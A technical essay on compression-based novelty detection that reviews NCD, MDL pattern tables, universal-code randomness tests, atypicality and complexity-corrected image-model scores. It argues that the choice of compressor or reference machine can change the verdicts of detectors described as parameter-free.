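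Senin, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Time series anomaly discovery with grammar-based compression*, measured how much the settings matter. Their detector slides a window along the series, turns each position into a SAX word and then compresses the sequence of words by replacing repeated pairs with rules. For example, it can rewrite

abc abc cba xxx abc abc cba

as R₁ xxx R₁, where R₁ stands for R₂ cba, and R₂ stands for abc abc. Each abc falls under two rules and each cba under one, but xxx falls under none, so the detector flags it. This locates what compresses badly without choosing a fixed length for the anomaly. In a year of electricity readings from a Dutch research centre, a variant that also measures distances between stretches of the series picked out weeks with public holidays.

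On a heart recording with one known anomaly, Senin and colleagues varied the window length from 10 to 500 readings, the number of segments from 3 to 20 and the alphabet from 3 to 12 letters. They tested a sample of the 88,380 possible combinations. The detector that counts rules found the anomaly with 1,460 of the settings, and the variant that measures distances found it with 7,100. They sensibly advise matching the window to a natural cycle, such as a heartbeat or a week, but this requires knowing something about the data.

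Their detector also shortens any run of identical words to a single word. This lets one rule cover stretches of different lengths, but an otherwise normal phase that lasts ten times too long can look normal.

### Learning a table of patterns

A general-purpose compressor gives no reason for its verdict beyond a number of bytes. Other detectors learn a short list of patterns from the normal data and use that list as the compressor, so a user can see which patterns an unusual item lacks. They choose the list by the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Among the available models H of the data D, it selects the one that minimises

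L(H) + L(D given H),

the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. A longer list of patterns shortens the second term but lengthens the first, so a pattern has to earn its place.

Consider 56 login records, each with a device and a place. In 32 of them, someone used a laptop in the office, and in 16, a phone on the train. The other eight are one-off combinations, in which each of four devices (laptop, phone, tablet and desktop) and each of four places (office, train, home and café) appears twice. A code table for these records could look like this:

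| Pattern | Times used | Codeword length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| laptop, office | 32 | 1 |
| phone, train | 16 | 2 |
| each of the eight devices and places on its own | 2 | 5 |

The records use the table 64 times, and the length of each codeword in bits is −log₂ of its share of those uses. A laptop in the office takes 1 bit and a phone on the train takes 2. A laptop on the train matches neither pair, so it needs separate entries for the laptop and the train, which take 10 bits together, although laptops and trains are both common.

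Without the two pairs, the table would contain only single devices and places, with codewords based on how often each occurs. A laptop on the train would then take 4.4 bits and the routine phone on the train 5.3 bits, so the detector would wrongly rank the phone record as more unusual. By the MDL principle, the table with the pairs is better, because they shorten the encoding of the 56 records from 258 bits to 144 and add only about 20 bits to the description of the table if it uses a similar code. Including the one-off combinations as patterns would add more bits than it saves.

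In 2011, Smets and Vreeken, in *The Odd One Out*, built a detector of this kind for data in which each record is a set of items, such as a shopping basket. Esther Galbrun explains in a survey that methods for finding frequent patterns produced so many that analysts risked being overwhelmed. Smets and Vreeken report that their code tables, by contrast, contain up to a few hundred entries on average, so a person can inspect a decision by hand. Their method can also identify which change would reverse a verdict. In the login example, replacing the train with the office would shorten the description from 10 bits to 1.

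Caleb Noble and Diane Cook applied the MDL principle to graphs in 2003. They used a program called Subdue, which looks for the piece of a graph that, when replaced by a single node, most shortens the description of the whole graph. It makes the replacement and repeats. Parts of the graph that Subdue compresses late, or hardly at all, count as anomalous. Leman Akoglu and colleagues published CompreX, which handles tables with fixed columns, in 2012. It groups related columns, learns a code table for each group, and scores a record by its total code length.

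All these detectors treat records with short codes as normal. If a fault in the login system deleted the place from a record, leaving only "laptop", the record would take 5 bits, half as many as a record of a laptop on the train. An empty record would need no bits and rank as the most normal. A detector for fixed columns can avoid this by treating "missing" as a value with its own codeword.

### Is there really nothing to set?

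Keogh and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid imposing "our prejudices, expectations, and presumptions" on the data. They admit that CDM depends on the compressor and its settings, but argue that this leaves no real choice, because one should use whichever compresses the data most. Cilibrasi and Vitányi likewise call NCD parameter-free, and robust because its success seemed not to depend on the type of compressor. CompreX was also advertised as parameter-free.

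Using the best compressor is a reasonable application of the MDL principle, but it does not always give the best distance. Cilibrasi and Vitányi acknowledge that NCD can move away from its ideal value even as every compressed file gets smaller, though they saw no clear case of this in their experiments. Suppose one compressor shrinks two files to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together, which gives an NCD of 0.5. A better one might shrink them to 80 bytes each and 140 together, which raises the NCD to 0.75.

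Cilibrasi and Vitányi's theory also requires that two copies of a file take hardly more space to compress than one. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega, 2005) showed that common compressors violate this condition when files are too large for the compressor's memory, although Cilibrasi and Vitányi had expected any reasonable compressor to meet it. The program bzip2 works on blocks of up to 900 kilobytes, so two copies of a file fit into one block only if the file is at most 450 kilobytes. *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, Cebrián Ramos's 2007 thesis, found that the normalized compression distance between a file and itself, which should be zero, was between 0.2 and 0.3 below this limit and between 0.25 and 0.9 above it.

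The limit for gzip is much lower, because it looks back only 32 kilobytes. A post on Digital Humanities Now reports that gzip produced an NCD of 0.97458 between a text of about 39,000 words and itself. By the time gzip reached the second copy, the start of the first was far out of range, so gzip had to compress the second copy almost from scratch.

This makes a novelty detector sensitive to the order of the normal data. If a bank's log has 100 bytes per record, gzip can refer back only to about the last 330 records. A monthly payroll run would look new every time, however many years of payroll runs the log contains. Moving an earlier run to the end of the log would make the next one look familiar, even though the log would contain the same records.

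### How much the compressor changes the result

Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, compared four compressors on the same task. She took 500 malicious Android apps from four families, picked one app at random from each family as a reference, and assigned every other app to the family whose reference was nearest by NCD. Random guessing among four families would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

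| Compressor | Files of all sizes | Only references under 200 KB | Only files under 200 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| lzma | 59.7 | 82.5 | 75.9 |
| PPMZ | 44.4 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| zlib | 33.3 | 29.2 | 37.9 |
| bz2 | 29.8 | 75.4 | 89.7 |

The compressor bz2 was the least accurate when files of all sizes were included, but the most accurate on small files. PPMZ came closest to compressing two copies of a file to the size of one, but it was never the most accurate, so that test is a poor guide to which compressor will work. When Borbely interleaved the two files in small chunks instead of placing one after the other, the accuracy of bz2 rose from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent, while that of zlib fell from 33.3 to 19.0.

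The experiment measured classification, not novelty detection, and using a single random reference per family makes the results noisy. All four percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/29, so the sample may have included as few as 29 small files. But the gap between 29.8 and 59.7 per cent on files of all sizes is too large to dismiss.

Much of the evidence for robustness came from easier conditions. In one test, Cilibrasi and Vitányi correctly grouped gene sequences, passages from a novel, music files and two kinds of computer program, but these differ so much that almost any compressor should separate them. Borbely points out that most other successes with NCD also involved small files. Cebrián Ramos considers NCD very good within each compressor's range, and he found that it withstands random errors well. When he replaced a growing share of the characters in literary texts with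 random ones, the grouping by author deteriorated only slowly.

### Rewriting the data

NCD is much less robust to a systematic change of encoding. Cilibrasi and Vitányi warn that comparing texts by the same author is "bound to fail" if some use 8-bit characters and others Unicode. They add that the difference would not matter for the ideal distance based on Kolmogorov complexity.

A common 16-bit encoding stores a zero byte with every English letter. The word "the" is three consecutive bytes in an 8-bit file, but in the 16-bit file zeros separate its letters. A compressor that looks for repeated stretches of bytes finds almost nothing to copy from one file to the other, so it treats a text and its exact transcription as unrelated. But a short program can insert or remove the zeros, so by the invariance theorem the Kolmogorov complexities of the two files differ by at most a small constant.

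The invariance theorem does not apply to compressors, because they are not universal machines. A universal machine can run the conversion program with a few extra bits, but gzip has no way to express "the same text with zeros in between". For a fixed compressor, a computable rewriting can change the code length by an amount that grows in proportion to the file.

People who use these methods therefore prepare the data carefully. Cilibrasi and Vitányi removed composers' names and titles from their music files. They also used MIDI files, which list the notes, because they feared that results for recorded sound would depend too much on how they digitised it. They accept that success "depends strongly on the judicious use of encoding". *Influence of music representation on compression-based clustering* compares groupings of the same music stored as binary code, as sound waves and as SAX letters.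 Keogh and colleagues removed formatting tags from customer questionnaires because the tags made unrelated ones look alike. For DNA, they found a specialised compressor essential.

Combining compressors adds as little overhead as combining predictors. An engineer can run four and keep the shortest output, adding two bits to record which one produced it. But if none of the four can detect that text is the same after the change from 8-bit to 16-bit characters, the combination can't either.

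### Security logs and trained compressors

A more recent attempt to use one method for many kinds of data is de la Torre-Abaitua, Lago-Fernández and Arroyo (2021), *A Compression-Based Method for Detecting Anomalies in Textual Data*. They collected known examples of normal and malicious text into k reference files, half of them for each class. For each new string s and reference file g, they used gzip to compute

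(C(gs) − C(g)) / C(s),

which is the extra length of s as a share of its compressed length on its own. These k numbers describe the string, and a standard classifier learns from them to separate the two classes.

The method correctly classified 95 per cent of web requests, 94 per cent of internet domain names and 90 per cent of text messages, with almost no preparation of the data. De la Torre-Abaitua and colleagues say they gave up some accuracy for adaptability, and that specialised methods are sometimes slightly better. But the classifier learned from equal numbers of normal and malicious examples, so the results do not show how well it would recognise a new kind of attack.

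The researchers also call the method parameter-free, although they tuned k and usually two settings of the classifier. They suspect that the best value of k depends on gzip's memory. The 8,000 web requests in the reference files averaged about 142 characters, which makes it possible to estimate the size of each file:

| Number of reference files, k | Approximate size of each file | Accuracy on web requests |
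|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142 KB | 84% |
| 16 | 71 KB | 88% |
| 32 | 36 KB | 93% |
| 80 | 14 KB | 95% |
| 160 | 7 KB | 95% |

Accuracy stops rising once the files fit within gzip's 32-kilobyte memory, as the researchers' explanation predicts. But memory cannot be the only reason that using more reference files improves accuracy. Domain names are so short that even with k = 8 each reference file had at most about 28 kilobytes, yet accuracy still rose from 90.3 per cent to 94.1 per cent at k = 80. More reference files also give the classifier more numbers to work with. De la Torre-Abaitua and colleagues tested only gzip, so it is unknown how the choice of compressor affected their results.

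Two papers on grouping and classifying data study or exploit such choices. Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) found that gradually destroying the structure of texts made the groupings worse where the structure had been strong. They also varied how many preceding symbols the compressor uses to predict the next one, which helped them work out what kind of data they had. *Context Steering* (2025) steers compression distances towards the distinctions a user cares about, instead of accepting whatever similarity the compressor finds.

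A trained neural network can also replace the compressor. Arithmetic coding turns any model that assigns probabilities to the next symbol into a compressor, and the output is at most about two bits longer than the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole file. Such a model can learn patterns that gzip cannot express, but better compression does not by itself make long codes a reliable sign of novelty. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave shorter codes to the unfamiliar images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

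## Detectors that compare two code lengths

An item with a short code under the model of normal data can still be novel, if a general-purpose code describes it in far fewer bits. This suggests encoding each item x twice, once with the model P of normal data and once with a compressor, and scoring the difference:

score(x) = −log₂ P(x) − C(x),

where C(x) is the compressed length in bits. This is the randomness deficiency with a computable estimate in place of K. Gzip compresses 1,000 zeros well enough to give the broken noisy sensor a high score.

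The false-alarm bound of 2^(−k) for a score of k bits holds for any compressor, because its proof uses only the Kraft inequality.

### An archiver as a test of randomness

Ryabko, Astola and Gammerman, in *Application of Kolmogorov complexity and universal codes to identity testing*, turn this score into a statistical test. They reject P when the score exceeds log₂(1/α), which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. They tried the test on four random-number generators that compute each number from the previous one by multiplying, adding and taking a remainder. They took eight bits from each number, compressed the result with the archiver ACE, and used a fair coin as P, so the first code length was the number of bits.

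| Generator | 400,000 bits compress to | 8,000,000 bits compress to |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 23, modulus 10⁸ + 1 | 390,240 | 7,635,936 |
| Multiplier 65,539, modulus 2³¹ (RANDU) | more than 400,000 | 7,797,984 |
| Two generators with a good reputation | more than 400,000 | more than 8,000,000 |

In the first row, ACE saved 9,760 bits on the shorter sequence. The probability that a fair coin would produce a sequence ACE could shorten by that much is at most 2^(−9760). Strictly, the archive must also mark its own end, but this adds only a few dozen bits. RANDU, a once widely used generator, passed at 400,000 bits and failed badly at eight million.

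The last row shows how much longer a compressor's output can be than K. A line of arithmetic and a starting value reproduce all eight million bits, so the ideal score would be nearly eight million. ACE cannot express that arithmetic, and the test accepts both generators as random.

Ryabko and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects a large class of departures. Statisticians call a code universal if its length per symbol approaches the best possible for every stationary and ergodic source, roughly one whose statistics do not drift and show up in any long enough sample. If P has a finite memory and the data come from a different stationary and ergodic source, the score under a universal code grows in proportion to the length of the data. This sense of "universal" is much weaker than the one for reference machines, because it concerns long-run statistical regularities and gives no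 guarantee about a particular short string.

In *Universal Codes as a Basis for Time Series Testing*, Ryabko and Astola also cover cases where the engineer knows only the general form of P. To test whether n bits come from a coin of unknown bias, they replace −log₂ P(x) with n · H(q), where q is the observed share of ones and

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the entropy in bits per toss. No coin gives the sequence a shorter code than n · H(q), so the false-alarm bound holds for every bias at once. The same method can test whether several series are independent or whether several samples share a source. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) uses the same baseline and rejects randomness when the compressed length falls at least m bits below it.

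### Atypicality

A monitoring system often has to find a strange stretch of unknown length inside a long record. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017) designed a detector for this task in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*. They call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to encode on its own than with the best code for typical data. Ryabko's earlier tests make the same comparison, although the three researchers believed, after reading hundreds of papers, nobody had explored this approach.

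Suppose that normal data contain one-third ones and a faulty source produces two-thirds ones. With the best code for each, both compress to 918 bits per thousand, so a detector that uses only compressed size cannot distinguish them. Comparing two code lengths for the same data reveals the fault, because the code for normal data uses 1,252 bits for a thousand bits from the faulty source, 333 more than the best code for that source.

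Høst-Madsen and colleagues decided against using Kolmogorov complexity as the second code length. It is incomputable. It is also defined only up to a constant, whereas the length under the typical code is accurate to within a few bits, so the two could not be compared fairly. They instead use a universal code in the statisticians' sense, and they insist on counting every bit a decoder would need.

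A decoder that reads a long stream of bits has to know when to switch from the typical code to the other one, and when to switch back. An atypical stretch therefore needs a header. A flag of τ bits announces it, where τ is about −log₂ of the probability that an atypical stretch starts, and a further log₂ l bits or so state its length l. The code must also convey the share q of ones, at a cost of about ½ log₂ l bits. For coin-like data, the total is

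l · H(q) + (3/2) log₂ l + τ.

Take the 100 tosses with 30 ones from a coin that should give a 1 with probability 0.1, and let τ be 10 bits.

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Number of ones and their arrangement | 91.3 |
| Length of the stretch, log₂ 100 | 6.6 |
| Flag, τ | 10.0 |
| Total for the atypical code | 107.9 |
| Length under the typical code | 110.3 |

The sequence is atypical by 2.4 bits. However, log₂ l only approximates the number of bits needed to encode a length. The full formula, log₂ l + log₂ log₂ l + …, continued as long as the terms are positive, gives 11.4 bits for a length of 100. The atypical code then needs 112.6 bits, and the same sequence is typical. Høst-Madsen and colleagues avoided Kolmogorov complexity because of its unknown constant, but their own classification of short sequences depends on terms of a few bits.

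### What the header buys

The flag works like the threshold in Ryabko's test, since a sequence must save at least τ bits to count as atypical. The bits needed to encode the length make the test stricter for longer sequences. For a fair coin and τ = 10, a sequence of 100 tosses needs 76 heads to be atypical, and one of 10,000 needs about 5,320.

Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that a fair coin produces an atypical sequence of length l with a probability of at most

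2^(1−τ) / l^(3/2).

For l = 100 and τ = 10, this is about one in 512,000. They hesitate to call such cases false alarms, arguing that a casino will want to investigate a gambler who wins for an improbably long time, whether the cause is fraud or luck.

Any toss in a long record belongs to infinitely many stretches, and each could look unusual by chance. Høst-Madsen and colleagues show that the probability that at least one of these stretches is atypical is still at most about 2^(−τ), times a factor that grows only with the square root of τ. They also claim that the length term is necessary, because without it every toss would belong to some atypical stretch with probability one.

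That claim seems to be wrong. Even if the code doesn't count the bits that encode a stretch's length, a stretch of l tosses is atypical only if its excess of heads over tails reaches roughly the square root of l · ln l, where ln is the natural logarithm. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about coin tossing, the excess eventually stays below a slower-growing bound, roughly the square root of l · ln ln l. So only finitely many stretches around a given toss can exceed the threshold, and with a large enough τ probably none will. The proof fails because it estimates how often the excess comes close to the threshold without requiring that it has not crossed earlier. A code that someone must be able to decode should still count the length, but leaving it out would not make everything atypical.

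### Finding inserted data

For real data, Høst-Madsen and colleagues use context tree weighting as the general-purpose code. It predicts each bit from the bits just before it and averages over many ways of choosing how far back to look. They rejected Lempel-Ziv compression because it learns too slowly to do well on short sequences.

When the typical distribution is unknown, the detector uses a second code of the same kind, trained on normal data and then frozen. Freezing is essential because a code that keeps learning soon adapts to the anomaly. One simulation trained the code on data that mostly repeated the pattern 101 and tested it on data that mostly repeated 100. Without freezing, the two code lengths differed so little that a user could easily miss the difference, even though the change of pattern was easy to see in the data.

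In one set of experiments, the normal data were 40,000 real coin tosses by two Berkeley undergraduates. The researchers inserted bits from another source and looked for the stretch with the greatest reduction in code length. The sources were a book, with a 1 wherever a word was longer than the one before, the random number generator RANDU, and a series of heart rates. The method found the inserted data each time. It also found fragments of bacterial DNA and HIV in human DNA, and a period of abnormal rhythm in a heart recording.

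These are single demonstrations, without detection rates or a comparison with other detectors. The search is also slow because it starts a new code at every position. It could not handle stretches longer than a few hundred symbols, so the researchers cut out the middle of the inserted DNA.

### Correcting image models for complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used the difference of two code lengths to explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns such high likelihood to images of house numbers. They compared 12 datasets, including single-colour images and random noise. Their models were Glow, which maps images reversibly to a Gaussian distribution, and PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones.

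PixelCNN++ gave simpler images shorter codes, averaging 0.25 bits per dimension for single-colour images, 1.19 for house numbers, 2.21 for unseen CIFAR-10 images and 8.22 for noise. Across all the datasets, the correlation between the log-likelihood and the size of the image as a PNG file was −0.96. Compressed size alone would have detected novelty about as well as the model.

Their score subtracts the compressed length:

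S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where p is the model and L(x) is the compressed length, both measured in bits per dimension. A high S means that the image is novel.

With the correction, the score marks both single-colour images and noise as novel, although the model's own code is very short for the first and very long for the second. The model uses about 770 bits for a single-colour image of 3,072 values, but the image could be encoded as 24 bits for the colour plus a short instruction to repeat it. For noise, the model uses 8.22 bits per value, about 680 bits more per image than storing each value directly in 8 bits.

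Serrà and colleagues tried three lossless image formats: PNG, JPEG2000 and the more recent FLIF. The table gives the AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is chance. (Another table in the paper gives the FLIF scores under the label PNG.)

| Novel images | Model alone | With PNG | With JPEG2000 | With FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
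| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.859 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 (varied photographs) | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

Every compressor improved on the model alone, and the improvement was large for the simple images. But replacing PNG with JPEG2000 raised the score on house numbers from 0.787 to 0.974 and lowered the score on CelebA from 0.794 to 0.701. The choice of compressor mattered most when Glow had trained on pictures of clothing and the novel images were handwritten digits. FLIF was almost perfect at 0.997, PNG scored 0.841, and JPEG2000 scored 0.493, which is no better than guessing.

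Serrà and colleagues found large differences between compressors in only a few cases, and a slight advantage for better compressors. They also tried taking the shortest output of several compressors, but this changed little because FLIF almost always gave the shortest. Yet JPEG2000 outperforms FLIF on four of the seven datasets in the table. A better compressor raises the scores of normal images as well as novel ones, so it helps only if it shortens the codes of novel images more.

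### Anomalies as complex as the normal data

The correction helps much less when the novel images are about as complex as the normal ones. When PixelCNN++ was used to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.583 with PNG, 0.514 with JPEG2000 and 0.535 with FLIF. Both datasets consist of small photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles, and some of their categories overlap. The two code lengths mostly reflect edges, textures and smooth areas, which are similar in both datasets. Glow's scores are inflated because the experiment compared novel images with Glow's training images. Even unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 in that comparison.

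Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, tested the corrected score with JPEG2000 and models of the same family as Glow, and found cases where it failed. After training on CIFAR-10, the score gave 0.94 for house numbers but only 0.53 for CelebA and 0.36 for TinyImageNet. After training on house numbers, it gave between 0.04 and 0.22 for CIFAR-10, faces and other photographs, which means it usually ranked them as more normal than house numbers.

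A weak compressor can make an unfamiliar image look less novel than a familiar one. Suppose that a model trained on house numbers needs 2 bits per value for a house number and 4 for a photograph, while the compressor needs 3 and 6. The scores, which are the model's bits minus the compressor's, are then −1 and −2, so the photograph looks less novel. Both scores are also negative, so a threshold based on the false-alarm bound would flag neither image, and the engineer has to set a threshold from normal data instead.

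Serrà and colleagues obtained 0.875 for TinyImageNet with JPEG2000, while Osada and colleagues obtained 0.36, a difference that is harder to explain. Differences in the models or in how the images were prepared may be responsible. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites an earlier detector whose AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had apparently learned to recognise blur.

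*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports that the underlying bias persists in diffusion models and rectified flows, two newer ways of generating images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes a remedy that adds noise to each image in an amount that depends on the image's similarity to the normal data. This corrected the rankings for ten pairs of datasets, even when the model received pure noise instead of the image. Evidently the model was responding to the amount of noise, and the similarity measure was detecting the novelty.

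Improving the model of normal data does not reliably fix the problem either, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). In its example, the normal data follow a bell curve centred on zero, but the model that best separates the anomalies is centred infinitely far away. This makes sense if all the anomalies lie on one side, because a model centred far away on the other side gives them all a low density. Such a model would be useless against anomalies from anywhere else, and its scores would no longer obey the false-alarm bound.

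Osada and colleagues keep complexity as a separate variable. They record two numbers for each normal image, its compressed size and its density after the model has mapped it onto the bell curve, and learn which pairs are common. They classify an image as novel if its pair is unusual. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of at least 0.83 on every novel dataset they tried. The compressor no longer needs to be efficient, since the detector learns what sizes to expect. But with another model, iResNet, the AUROC fell to 0.11 on one set of artificial noise images. The researchers also did not test whether the method can recognise unfamiliar objects in otherwise similar photographs.

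Bomatter and colleagues avoid using a compressor because, they argue, the choice of complexity estimate "can be arbitrary" and some kinds of data have no suitable compressor. Their detector maps an image onto what should be Gaussian noise, then tests whether its 3,072 values have the right distribution and are free of regular patterns. It consistently beat plain likelihood and two other methods in their comparisons between datasets. This approach replaces the choice of compressor with a choice of statistical tests and of a map. Many maps turn the normal data into Gaussian noise, and whether an image looks suspicious can depend on which one is used.

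### The universal critic

People who train programs to generate or compress images want a function that measures how unrealistic a single image is. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) argues that the right function is the randomness deficiency under the distribution P of realistic images, and calls it a universal critic. This version of the deficiency is −log₂ P(x) − K(x), where the machine used to define K does not receive a description of P. Realism depends on P, so a handwritten digit is realistic when P is a distribution of handwritten digits but unrealistic when P is a distribution of photographs.

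Theis writes K(x) as the code length under a weighted mixture of all computable distributions. Like the universal test, the critic loses at most a constant to a test for one particular source Q of unrealistic images, here log₂(1/π) bits if Q has weight π in the mixture. A critic that sees a batch of B images from the same source incurs this loss only once, so its average score per image is at least

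D(Q, P) − (1/B) log₂(1/π),

where D(Q, P) is the relative entropy, the average number of bits by which an image from Q favours Q over P. Suppose D is 100 bits and log₂(1/π) is 10,000. For a single image the guarantee is worthless, but for a batch of 1,000 it is 90 bits per image.

The critic does not detect a program that has memorised its training photographs and outputs one of them. Describing that program requires describing all the photographs, so its weight is tiny. Theis considers this correct because each photograph is realistic. Used as a novelty detector, the critic will therefore pass a replayed recording of normal data, however suspicious the replay is.

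Theis regards the score of Serrà and colleagues as an approximation to the universal critic, and he takes its success as support for the definition. He says the problem with image models "virtually disappears" once one subtracts the compressed length, but this overstates the case given the results for CIFAR-100 and those of Osada and colleagues. He leaves open how to build a practical critic that a program can train against. This is harder than detection, because training will push the program toward any unrealistic image that the compressor fails to compress well.

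*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) finds a use for the critic that does not require computing it. The paper defines a critic as, in effect, the logarithm of an e-test. Any lossless compressor with a prefix code provides one. The length of the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses, suitably scaled, is another, and it can expose people who invent "random" tosses with runs that are too short.

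Hamdi and colleagues prove that a lossy compression scheme can satisfy the universal critic without using more bits than the theoretical minimum. The sender and receiver don't need to share the large supply of random bits that earlier theory had suggested, unless the critic can inspect impractically large batches. Since the scheme satisfies the most demanding critic possible, it also satisfies every weaker one, including a human viewer, without anyone having to calculate K.

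### Codes, headers and decimal places

All these detectors leave choices to the designer, even those whose authors call them parameter-free:

| Detector | General-purpose code | Header or threshold | Form of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryabko and colleagues | the archiver ACE | threshold of log₂(1/α) | eight bits from each number |
| Høst-Madsen and colleagues | context tree weighting | flag of τ bits, plus the length | bits, such as whether each heart rate exceeds the last |
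| Serrà and colleagues | PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF | no header; threshold left to the user | 32 × 32 pixels, 8 bits per value |
| Theis | mixture of all computable distributions | weights of the distributions | any finite string |

Høst-Madsen and colleagues point out that a user can rank stretches by the number of bits saved and examine those with the largest savings first, without choosing τ. But an automatic alarm still needs a threshold.

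Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2017), in a companion paper also titled *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, extend atypicality to real-valued measurements, whose code length depends on their numerical precision. A reading x with r binary digits after the point has a code length of about −log₂ f(x) + r, where f is the density. If both codes come from densities, r appears in both lengths and cancels, so the precision need not be specified. Their general-purpose code uses a collection of standard signal models, with extra bits to identify the model and encode its parameters. The usual formula for those extra bits omits a constant. The omission is harmless when comparing similar models, but Sabeti and Høst-Madsen warn that in atypicality detection it critically affects both detection and false alarms, so they developed two codes with exact lengths.

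The drawback of the cancellation is that the detector misses a single exact zero from an unplugged instrument, which the randomness deficiency would flag. A smooth density treats the last digits of a reading as noise, so it cannot give 0.000000 a much shorter code than 0.000001, and the zero looks like any other reading near the centre.

Precision does not cancel when Serrà and colleagues compare a model with a compressor, because the compressor counts the bits of an actual file. If the model gives densities for pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, its code lengths are 8 bits per value lower than those for the original 256 levels. The user must add these bits back before comparing the model's code lengths with the size of a compressed file. Omitting them would not change how images rank, but it would make a fixed threshold wrong.

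Changing the colour format shifts the density by a different amount for each image. This shift cancels in a ratio of two densities, but PNG applied to the converted file is a new code, and its lengths need not change by the same amount. A detector that subtracts a compressed length can therefore rank the same photographs differently after conversion from RGB to HSV.

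## How far the choice of machine can move a verdict

No theorem limits how much a change of file format can alter the size of a PNG file. If a universal reference machine replaces PNG, a lossless computable change of format amounts to a change of machine, and the invariance theorem limits its effect to a constant that depends on the machines and not on the item. Bédard, like many others, calls this constant irrelevant for long enough strings, which is true of complexity per symbol. But a novelty detector compares an item's score with a threshold or with other items' scores, and the constant can change the result however long the items are.

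### A gap that varies from item to item

The additive constant limits how much a string's complexity can differ between two machines, but the actual difference can vary from string to string. The difference therefore may not cancel when one compares two items, whereas a fixed offset, such as the 273.15 degrees between the Celsius and Kelvin scales, would.

Let v be an interpreter that runs V's programs on U, and u an interpreter that runs U's programs on V. The two halves of the invariance theorem then give

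−|v| ≤ K_V(x) − K_U(x) ≤ |u| for every x.

An item's randomness deficiency is a code length that depends only on P, minus the item's complexity. Replacing U with V can therefore raise the item's score by up to |v| bits or lower it by up to |u| bits. In the worst case, the higher of two scores falls by |u| while the lower one rises by |v|, so two items are sure to keep their order only if their scores on U differ by more than |u| + |v|.

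Suppose |u| is 500 bits and |v| is 300. An item that scores 700 on U may score only 200 on V, while an item that scores 0 on U may score 300 on V. The first item then looks like a clear anomaly on U and the second looks normal, but the second has the higher novelty score on V.

Changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two million-bit records with scores of 15 and 25 as easily as that of two short records with the same scores, because only the difference between the scores matters.

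If the threshold is fixed in advance, even a uniform offset can change the verdict. Requiring a print command in Python adds 56 bits to any program that consists of a single expression, including the one for the alternating string 0101…01. The strings these programs produce keep their ranking, but the alternating string's score under a fair coin falls from 36 bits to −20, so it no longer raises an alarm.

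### Building a string into the machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme case, in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural machine U, s almost certainly has no short program, and its probability under the universal prior is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when given the one-bit program 0, so the universal prior for that machine gives s a probability above one half.

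If P is a fair coin, s scores about zero bits on U and 999,999 bits on the second machine. No string of the same length can score higher, even though s is an ordinary record of coin tosses.

The false-alarm bound still holds, provided the designer picks s before the tosses. A fair coin then has only a 2^(−1,000,000) chance of producing s. If the designer picks s afterwards, the score is not evidence against a fair coin.

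Müller points out that the second machine needs one extra bit to run U's programs, whereas U needs the whole of s to emulate the second machine. He takes this asymmetry as a sign that the second machine is unnatural, and tries to use it to rank machines.

The inequality above turns the observation into a price. Since |v| ≥ K_U(x) − K_V(x), making x look k bits simpler than it is on U takes a machine whose interpreter on U is at least k bits long. Little more than k bits is needed on top of some fixed instructions. Let w be the first k bits of a shortest program for x on U, and define

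V(0q) = U(wq) and V(1q) = U(q).

This shortens the description of x by at least k − 1 bits and lengthens that of any other string by at most one bit. The interpreter for V has to contain w and a few bits to mark where w ends.

A machine that gives s a short description must have s built into it, and anyone who read the machine's specification would find a million bits of gibberish there. But a detector with a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate raises an alarm at 20 bits, so a bias of 20 bits can change its verdict. Three characters of program text hold 24 bits, so nobody could tell from an interpreter's length whether it contains a bias of that size.

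Few normal records will score 20 bits or more on any machine, because the records that score that high have a total probability of at most one in a million under P. This limits the number of false alarms, but the machine's designer can still choose which records cause them. In a bank, they could be the payments of one particular customer, as long as those payments are rare enough among all the bank's payments.

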